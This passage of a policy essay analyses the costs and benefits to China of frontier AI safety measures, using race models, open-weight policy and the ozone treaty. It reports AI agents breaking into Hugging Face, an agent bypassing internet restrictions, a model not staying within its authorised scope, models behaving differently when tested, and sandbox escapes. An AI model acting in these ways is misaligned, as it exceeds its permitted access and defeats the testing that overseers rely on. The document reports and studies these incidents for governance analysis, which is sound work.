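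The EU's Code of Practice gives even less information about cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code contains no estimate and warns only that work on the gravest risks deserves "significant investment of time and resources". The same article cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on how people use AI, such as in hiring. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that big companies could comply with most of the draft's heaviest requirements.

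These estimates cover testing, paperwork and reporting, but not the revenue a company would lose if a test showed that it should not release its model.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Let T be the fixed yearly cost of a frontier safety policy, K its contingent cost and p the chance that a model crosses a threshold in a given year. The expected cost for the year is then:

T + p × K

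Suppose a policy requires a developer to test a model and hold it back if it crosses a threshold. To use invented numbers, tests and paperwork cost 20 million yuan, and holding back the model would cost another 2 billion. If the chance of crossing the threshold is 1 per cent, the expected cost is 40 million yuan. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected cost is just over 1 billion. A developer would therefore consider the same policy cheap in the first case but not in the second.

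The benefit of a precaution also rises as models become more capable. A precaution that would be wasteful today may be worthwhile once a model can help someone make a biological weapon. This is the argument for if-then commitments, and it is a good one if tests can show whether a model has that ability.

Developers often can't tell whether a model is dangerous enough to need precautions. Zhang recounts that Anthropic, after extensive tests in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold. If a policy requires precautions whenever the danger is uncertain, a developer may have to pay for them on a harmless model, but if it requires proof of danger first, they may come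 too late.

Developers also have a strong motive to back out when a commitment becomes expensive. They will probably cross a threshold with their newest and most valuable model, after they have paid to train it. Zhang and colleagues cite the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argued that the high cost of pausing encourages superficial compliance. A company might choose easy tests or set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them.

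Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is evidence of how large the contingent cost can look. The pledge was the most expensive promise in the company's safety policy, which was the first for frontier AI when it was published in September 2023. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stopped alone would bear the whole cost while its rivals could carry on and create much the same danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows gradually and no single moment forces a company to stop.

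OpenAI's experience later in 2026 shows that a developer may pause anyway. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company suspended some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a report that it had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

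OpenAI did not publish what any of this cost. It could keep selling its existing models, so the immediate effect was mainly delay, and the August pause was short. Losing a planned flagship release is more serious. In both cases, a frontier company was reacting to its own accidents under intense public scrutiny, so they are weak evidence that a Chinese company would do the same because of a test result. But they show that a pause of a few weeks need not ruin a developer. The pause Anthropic declined to promise was different because it had no fixed end.

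A Chinese policy would be cheaper if it put milder steps first. Zhang's study of open-weight models describes policies that restrict a model to verified users at a lower threshold and forbid public release only at a higher one. Anthropic applied the stricter limit to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, but still let selected organisations use it for defensive work, which preserved some of the model's value. A company can limit access this way only while it controls the weights.

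### What limits on open weights would cost China

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that run on servers they control, so a rule against publishing weights would hardly affect their main business. It would affect DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu much more. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes their models as cheaper than the closed American ones, and customers can adapt them and run them on their own computers. A European bank that would never send its records to a server in China might still run a Chinese model in its own building, so a developer that offered only an online service would probably lose the bank as a customer.

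China's shortage of chips makes it harder for its developers to keep model weights private. A foreign company that downloads a model supplies its own computing power. If the Chinese developer kept the weights private, it would have to serve that company with its own scarce chips or rent more abroad.

Open weights also bring influence. Programmers who build products on Qwen or DeepSeek get used to Chinese tools and may stay with them for the next version. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Qwen is among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks the stakes could be enormous for the Chinese AI industry if Beijing cut off the supply, and that start-ups and research institutions abroad would suffer even more. Their dependence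 gives China influence, but it also means that a sudden change of policy would damage China's reputation as a supplier.

These benefits are hard to convert into yuan. A developer collects no fees from free downloads, and it might earn more from some customers if they had to pay for its online service. A better way to judge how much the Chinese government values the strategy is to look at what it has been willing to protect.

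In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Webster points out that in the same speech Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these aims.

The export controls that the Commerce Ministry proposed in October are more revealing, because the government had to choose how to treat open release. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict sending the weights of some leading models abroad. A ministry spokesperson gave safety reasons for the curbs, including the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. Yet the draft offered automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. *The 'technology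 export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, said this and similar arrangements amounted to "immediate approval upon filing". The government thus tried to spare open release even in a rule it justified partly by the danger of misuse.

But the government's support has limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July, from unnamed sources, that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to top models. Policy analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that regulation might soon change as Chinese models neared the frontier. The October proposal was still a draft in November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that its scope was unsettled.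 If officials stopped granting licences automatically, the licence requirement could become a real barrier.

Part of the strategy would survive a limit on weights. The October draft exempts access through apps, websites and online services, so Chinese companies could still sell access to foreigners who trusted them with their data. Alibaba has already released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. That weakens the claim that Chinese developers have to publish the weights of all their models, although Alibaba can sell access through its large cloud business, which a start-up such as Moonshot AI lacks.

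Timing also matters, because a company can publish weights later but cannot take them back. A three-month delay for testing would preserve the option of an open release, but the company would lose some users. If only one company had to wait, those users might move to another Chinese model. If every Chinese developer had to wait, some might choose foreign open models, which Nvidia and others are trying to make more widely available.

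Open release can damage China's position too. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If a Chinese model were involved in something much worse, foreign governments might ban the whole family of models, and China would lose the influence it had gained by giving them away.

Some developers have reduced a model's hacking abilities before release, which is less expensive than withholding its weights. Tencent did this with Hy4, released in November 2026, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not perfect. The model may become less useful for defensive security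 work, which requires many of the same skills, and a determined user may be able to restore some of the lost abilities with further training.

### Which steps are still cheap

Incident reporting and dangerous capability evaluations are cheap. Even allowing generously for China's chip shortage, they would probably cost a large developer no more than a few per cent of what it spends on training. Small developers would need an exemption or a shared set of tests. Basic protection for unreleased weights is also cheap, since a company needs most of it anyway to keep out thieves, but security that could stop a foreign intelligence service is not.

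A written frontier safety policy is cheap if crossing a threshold leads first to more tests, tighter security, the removal of dangerous skills or a few weeks' delay. If the policy can forbid an open release, it is cheap only while models are well below the threshold. Models may no longer be that far below the threshold for hacking, given what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox. China would lose users and influence that its government has tried to protect if it banned the publication of weights, and an open-ended pause in training would be expensive for any developer. Kodama's argument can support these two measures only if they would reduce the danger to China enough to justify these losses.

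## How much China's own measures would lower its risk

Chinese regulators can order Alibaba and DeepSeek to test their models, but they have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic. China's benefit from its own safety measures therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from Chinese systems and how much of that danger the measures remove.

### A test for acting alone

China gains by acting alone if:

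H × s × r × L > C

H is the probability of a global AI catastrophe if China does nothing new, and s is the share of that probability due to Chinese systems. The measure removes a fraction r of that share, so the fall in probability from the earlier calculation is d = Hsr. L and C are still China's loss and the measure's cost.

To use invented numbers, suppose H is 2 per cent, s is 25 per cent, r is 10 per cent and L is $20 trillion, about a year of Chinese output. The measure then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion to China. If it costs $100 million, the benefit is 100 times the cost.

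The next table keeps H and L as they are and varies the other two factors.

| Share due to Chinese systems (s) | Measure removes 10% | Measure removes 1% | Measure removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| 1% | $400 million | $40 million | $4 million |

At a cost of $100 million, the measure is worth adopting in five of the nine cases and breaks even in the top right-hand corner. It is not worth adopting in the other three, where Chinese systems contribute little to the danger and the measure does little to reduce it. A measure that cost $5 billion would be worth adopting only in the top left-hand corner. The argument for cheap measures therefore holds under quite pessimistic assumptions about either s or r, but not about both.

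The cost and the probability must cover the same period. If the $100 million is a yearly cost and the 2 per cent is the risk over ten years, the total cost is $1 billion and the benefit is only ten times that.

The economist Li Gan cites widely differing estimates of H in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, and a group of forecasters put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 per cent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 75 per cent for a period of very rapid development with little attention to safety. These figures refer to different events and periods, so they can't be averaged, but all exceed the 2 per cent in the example. An official who thought the true figure was below 0.02 per cent would reject even the $100 million measure.

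The $20 trillion figure for L is also debatable. It comes to about $14,000 per person in China, which is far too low for a disaster that killed a large part of the population. But the total might be too high for rulers who expected to survive in office.

### The share due to Chinese systems

Nobody has measured s, but counting models gives a crude figure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a count of "notable" models released in 2024, of which 24.2 per cent came from China and 64.5 per cent from the United States. But a model could qualify as notable because researchers cited it often or because it cost more than $1 million to train. One model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen might contribute more to the danger than all the others on the list.

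How much China's own measures would lower its risk also depends on the type of catastrophe. A terrorist needs a model that is capable enough and easy to misuse, so they might choose a Chinese open-weight model over a stronger American one that refuses dangerous requests and runs on a company's servers. Loss of control is more likely to begin with the most capable systems, which are mostly American.

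Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a framework for thinking about loss of control when one country leads and another follows. It covers the period from when the leader builds an "Automated Coder", a system that can automate machine-learning engineering, until a system surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months for the leader.

The follower starts six months behind, which is within the range of estimates for China's lag. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's discoveries. Diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped advancing.

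Each country's systems create a hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The hazard rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn more. Gan assumes that the follower adds no hazard until it has its own Automated Coder. After that, the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

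The follower's share of the danger turns out to depend on what the leader does.

| Leader's course | Chance of catastrophe | Due to leader | Due to follower | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67 points | 13 points | About 16% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 19 points | 10 points | About a third |
| Goes slowly throughout and spends more on safety | 41% | 11 points | 31 points | About three quarters |

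When the leader goes slowly throughout, the follower has time to develop dangerous capabilities, and most of the remaining risk comes from the follower's systems. If China is the follower, its share of the risk would grow as the United States became more careful. A Chinese official who expects American companies to race has less reason to believe that Chinese precautions will matter.

These results assume that the danger from both countries ends when either of them reaches the finish, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. Gan also considers what happens if the follower keeps going until it finishes too. In a full-speed race, a catastrophe is then 99 per cent likely, and raising the follower's safety learning to the leader's level lowers that only to 94 per cent. If the leader pauses for a year, the same improvement lowers the risk from 94 to 62 per cent.

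The reason is simple arithmetic. Let a be the chance that an American system causes a catastrophe and b the chance that a Chinese one does, and suppose that the two are independent. If China reduces b by a fraction r, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens falls by:

r × b × (1 − a)

Suppose b is 20 per cent and China halves it. If a is 5 per cent, the total risk falls by 9.5 percentage points. If a is 75 per cent, it falls by only 2.5 points, because China would probably suffer a catastrophe anyway. The test for acting alone doesn't account for this effect, which matters little when the risks are small but a great deal when they are as large as Gan's.

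Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario. The six-month lag, the 18-month race and the 75 per cent risk from a leader at full speed are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumed, without deriving it from evidence, that a follower is harmless before it has an Automated Coder. That assumption is more plausible for loss of control than for misuse, since GLM-5.3 can already build working attacks on a web browser. For a pandemic made with an open-weight model, s could be substantial long before any Chinese company automates its own engineering.

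### Whether safety policies work

Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice "remains limited". Their report, which draws on more than 100 experts, covers measures including dangerous capability evaluations and frontier safety policies. Companies report few incidents and outsiders can monitor little of what they do, so researchers can't easily tell how much a policy reduces risk or whether a company follows it consistently.

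There is better evidence that tests change what companies do than that they prevent harm. In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic, added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But nobody knows whether any of these decisions prevented an attack or an accident.

A test can also miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Another common method is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Its results vary with the testers' instructions, how many attempts they make and which tools they give the model. A model may still be dangerous even if the testers find nothing. And when a company decides that a model's risk is low enough for release, outsiders have no established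 way to check that judgement before the model is released.

China's measures lower its risk only if a test covers the danger and detects it, and the precaution that follows works, so r is the product of three rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China's tests cover half of the ways a Chinese system could cause a catastrophe, detect half of the dangers they cover, and lead to a precaution that works in 40 per cent of the cases detected. Then r is 10 per cent. If models learn to hide their abilities and the tests detect only one danger in ten, r falls to 2 per cent. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the measure would still be worth $2 billion to China.

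The tests that Zhang and colleagues propose for China would miss models that a company used only internally, and developers could study the test suite in advance. Users can also strip many of the cheapest precautions out of an open-weight model.

The precautions most likely to work on open-weight models are removing dangerous skills before release and withholding the weights. Withholding the weights is expensive for China, so a cheap policy may have a low r. If withholding the most dangerous models removed 30 per cent of the Chinese share of the risk, it would be worth $30 billion in the example, which could still justify a large commercial loss. With an H of 0.2 per cent, it would be worth only $3 billion.

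Withholding a Chinese model would delay a terrorist attack very little if the terrorist could download an equally capable model from another country. The delay would be longer if the Chinese model would otherwise be the only open-weight model with the dangerous ability, as it might be for some months after release.

A measure may work even if there is little evidence that it does, and in the example the break-even value of r is only 0.1 per cent. It is hard to be confident that competent testing would achieve less than that. Incident reporting would also help officials estimate r. A regulator that learned how often safeguards failed could drop the measures that did no good and strengthen the others.

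### Free-riding and the hazard externality

Other countries would benefit from China's precautions too. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $100 trillion, the original measure would be worth $50 billion to other countries and $10 billion to China. If it cost $100 million, China should adopt it even if other countries paid nothing. If it cost $30 billion, China would lose $20 billion by acting alone, although the world as a whole would gain $30 billion.

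A developer that speeds up adds to a danger that everyone shares but counts only its own part of the loss. Gan calls this effect the hazard externality. Because of it, a country that considers only itself will take fewer precautions than would be best for the world. This is a strong reason to doubt that China would adopt expensive measures, such as a long pause, out of self-interest, but a weak reason to doubt that it would adopt measures whose benefit to China alone exceeds their cost.

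A country is most tempted to free-ride when another's precautions can replace its own, as when Chinese patients use a vaccine developed by American scientists. Anthropic's tests of Claude, however, do not make Qwen safer. Foreign governments also test Chinese models, as AISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Beijing could read their results for free. But they usually test an open-weight model only after its release, when it is too late to withhold it.

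The temptation to skip a precaution is greater when it requires slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that the usual case for racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. It argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. Testing a model for a few days hardly slows a developer, so a state can do it without first settling whether racing is in its interest.

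Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety takes time, so a developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety. The developer with the highest score wins the race, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each developer can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut safety too.

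For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.6. If the follower takes no precautions, its score is 0.6, so the leader must keep its safety level below 0.3 to win. If the follower's capability were only 0.3, the leader could choose a safety level of almost 0.6 and still win. A close follower can therefore make the leader more reckless even if the follower never wins.

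Chinese restraint could also reduce the danger to China by widening the American lead, because American companies might then feel able to take more care with their own systems. But cheap tests would barely change the gap, so they would bring little of this benefit. China would have to fall further behind to get more of it.

### Three labs with a shared danger

Gan estimates how much one AI company can achieve alone in a race between three equal companies. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a large commercial prize, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

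Before changing the rules, Gan considers a basic case in which each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety and 50 per cent for capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

| Rules | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race and spend 5% on safety | 75% |
| Labs race and spend 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| Labs keep a common pace and spend 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| Labs keep a common pace and spend 25% on safety | 4.1% |

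When every lab devotes 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, the racing labs respond by putting all the rest into capability. They go faster because the race has become less dangerous, which cancels part of the benefit. The risk still falls by more than 21 points without any agreement on speed.

A common pace lowers the risk much more. It stretches the period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69, which gives safety researchers more time to learn. The labs choose this pace jointly to maximise their combined value. A single lab would not keep to it voluntarily, because it could improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up.

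If one lab adopts the common pace alone, the other two slow down only part of the way, from using 50 per cent of their computing power to using 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what it would be if all three labs followed the same rule. With milder restraint, the share is 28 to 30 per cent.

Gan also separates the effect of the hazard externality from that of the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 per cent, while a racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference and the externality for 0.5. The split is more even for the chance of catastrophe, and it depends on which of the two Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap in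 that chance between racing and a common pace.

If rivalry between states works in a similar way, free-riding may be a smaller obstacle to Chinese restraint than the wish to get ahead. But the result depends on how dangerous the race is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75 to 25 per cent, the contest accounts for only 44 per cent of the gap on average.

The 75 per cent again comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan also fixes the labs' starting speed and adjusts the value of being early until racing at that speed makes sense. The comparison between one lab and three is more informative than any single percentage, but it should be applied to China with care because it treats the labs as equals and leaves out foreign rivals. China's developers are behind, and the Chinese government can impose rules on all of them at once, which a single company cannot do to its competitors.

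### When rivals slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study whether two competing firms would ever slow down without a government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the leading firm passes the threshold. After that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the leader moves further ahead of the threshold.

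The outcome depends on how dangerous a race would be:

- If the danger is low, the firms race, because a firm that kept to the safe pace would give up more profit than the added safety was worth.
- If the danger is moderate, the firms may either race or pace themselves. Each will hold back if it expects the other to respond in kind, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races.
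- If the danger is high, permanent racing breaks down. Even against a rival that never slows, the leader gains by pausing for a while.

The boundaries between these cases depend on three numbers. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival improves, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Racing is the only outcome of the three when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and is no longer an outcome when the hazard is above (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety progressed at 90 per cent of the firms' top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes firms more willing to slow down because they give up less growth by waiting for it.

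Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that keeps a new model secret for several months can build a lead before its rival notices and reacts. In the moderate case, the firms can hold back only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached a different conclusion, that developers who know more about one another's capabilities can become more reckless. In their model, each developer makes one choice and cannot react afterwards, so a developer that learns its rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can observe each other and respond, so they can punish a rival that speeds up. The relationship between the United States and China is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, provided that each country can see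 what the other is doing.

For a country that is behind, Fudenberg and Koh's most important assumption is that only the leader's capability creates danger, so s is zero for the follower until it catches up. When the firms set their own pace, the follower races to close the gap while the leader waits. If this described the two countries accurately, cheap measures in China would give it almost no direct protection. But the assumption fits misuse poorly, because a terrorist does not need the world's best model to cause harm.

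*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result than Fudenberg and Koh. In its model, the advantage of finishing first can make rivals race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The result depends largely on whether a player can prevent the disaster by holding back. If its rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the player suffers the same loss whether it races or holds back, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can make everyone safer by pausing, at least for a time.

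Gan's three-lab model and Fudenberg and Koh's model are mainly about firms that care about profit. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They add that firms would slow down more readily if they counted the harm to society as well as their own losses. A government has more to lose than a company's profits, which is a reason to expect it to show more restraint. But it may also want to lead in AI for military reasons that no company has.

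### What happened with the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A CFC molecule does the same damage wherever somebody releases it, so every country has a reason to let others pay for the alternatives. Yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut production under the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country eventually joined.

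The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, attributed much of the Montreal Protocol's success to national self-interest. He cited American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on how one values deaths far in the future, but the benefit would have exceeded the cost even if the estimates were off by a large margin.

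The United States was one of the largest users of CFCs, so s was high. Replacing the chemicals would certainly reduce emissions, so r was high too. Scientists were also confident about the damage, especially after they discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. An AI safety measure in China has none of these advantages to the same degree, but its cost is also low, at least if it is limited to tests and reporting.

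China did not sign the ozone protocol in 1987. It was much poorer than the United States, its past emissions were small, and its refrigerator production was growing rapidly. Along with India, it argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for the solution.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost to developing countries of giving up CFCs. They planned to spend $160 million over the first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave them another incentive to join. Gan cites Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply.

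China's behaviour over CFCs suggests that it will not always pay for measures that protect it from a shared danger, since Chinese people would also have benefited from a healthier ozone layer in 1987. But China now has far more money, and testing AI models would cost it much less relative to its economy than replacing CFCs did then. It is also one of the two countries that build most frontier models, so it has less reason to see the danger as somebody else's fault.

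Joining the protocol did not guarantee that Chinese companies would obey it. China was supposed to have stopped producing CFCs for most uses by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase there came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators found that manufacturers were using the banned chemical to make insulating foam because it was cheap and worked well.

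The Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and shut down illegal production. By 2019, according to Sunyoung Park and colleagues, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below their level before the increase. The state enforced the rule quickly once the violation had become an international embarrassment, but only after missing or tolerating it for several years.

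Scientists used air samples, including some collected at stations in South Korea and Japan, to discover the emissions, so they did not need permission to enter a Chinese factory. Foreign institutes can likewise download and test an open-weight model, but they cannot do this with a model that a Chinese company keeps on its own servers and uses only internally.

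## Whether China's leaders see the danger

Nobody outside the top of the Party knows how likely Xi Jinping thinks an AI catastrophe is. Outsiders have to infer it from speeches, plans, technical guidance and the advice that reaches him. A phrase from Xi counts for much more than technical guidance, because ministries have to respond to what he says, while a standards committee can publish guidance that nobody has to follow.

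### The official record

| Statement | Issued by | Authority | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | The Party's Central Committee | Highest | None, only a call to oversee AI safety |
| Remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Xi Jinping | Highest | "Unprecedented" risks in general |
| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Highest | Misuse, and AI beyond human control |
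| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Central Committee and State Council (the cabinet) | Very high | AI security incidents |
| Essay, September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | High | Subversion, hacking, spying and three others |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised 2025 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | Low, not binding | Nearly thirty, including weapons and power-seeking AI |

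The clearest language about catastrophe comes from the bodies with the least power.

In April 2025, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials. He gave more attention to making China self-reliant in chips and software.

Xi returned to the subject in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference for the first time (ul Khaliq 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). In his speech, he repeated the call for early warning and emergency response, said that AI must always remain under human control, and asked how people could get along with "thinking machines" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). But he put innovation and open source first, and his passage on risk didn't mention biological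 weapons or AI that copies itself. At his first formal meeting with ministers that year, he had compared AI to the industrial revolution and urged them to remove obstacles to its development (TechRadar 2026, *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*).

The Third Plenum was a meeting of the Central Committee that set economic and social policy for several years. Its decision included a single clause calling for systems to oversee AI safety. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the clause appears in a passage on public security, close to disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the decision deals with online content elsewhere. He concludes that the Party had large threats to public safety in mind. Later commentaries were less consistent. An official explainer mentioned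 jobs, privacy and relations between countries, but an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

The National Emergency Response Plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. It requires officials to prepare for them, but does not show what officials expect to happen. The term could cover a failed hospital system or a runaway model.

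The AI Safety Governance Framework was much more specific. Its 2024 version said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 revision added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to the Straits Times article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said a new principle in the revision was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

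The 2025 revision also applies the phrase "loss of control" to expertise in missiles and in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). By this the drafters meant that terrorists might get hold of the knowledge, not that an AI system might escape its operators. They recommended keeping such material out of training data. For runaway systems, they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". They said open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions, but in response they proposed only a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another.

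Researchers from universities, Alibaba, Huawei and government-linked institutes helped write the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is good evidence of what China's technical experts worry about, but it does not show that anyone on the Politburo shares their worries.

By the autumn of 2026, regulators had real incidents to discuss. On 1 September, Wang Lihong briefed reporters on AI risks. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) identifies her as a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity bureau. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack real systems outside it. Her rank is modest, but she described loss of control as something that already happens.

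### Chen Yixin's essay

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it Beijing's most senior and most detailed account so far of AI's security risks. "Most detailed" is fair, but Xi Jinping, who is more senior than Chen, had spoken on the subject in July.

Chen listed six risks. The first was that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn the public against the Party. The others were cyberattacks, spying, foreign monopolies over technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in hacking, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in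 cyber threat warning*).

The fifth risk, disruption of social governance, is the closest to a risk of accidents. In the long excerpt published in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, and laws that lag behind the technology, all of which are problems of administration. An AFP report carried in Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* notes that he did not address existential risk or the case for slowing down.

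Some of his remedies would still help against a catastrophe. According to Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*, he proposed a platform for supervising AI security, better early warning, regular guidance for companies and more research on Chinese chips. The platform could check AI models for biological weapons skills if someone added that test.

A security minister can be expected to write about enemies, so his silence on runaway AI is only weak evidence that the leadership ignores it. But four days later his ministry released details of AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly set up an "underground forum", according to China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). This may refer to the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

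### What *anquan* can mean

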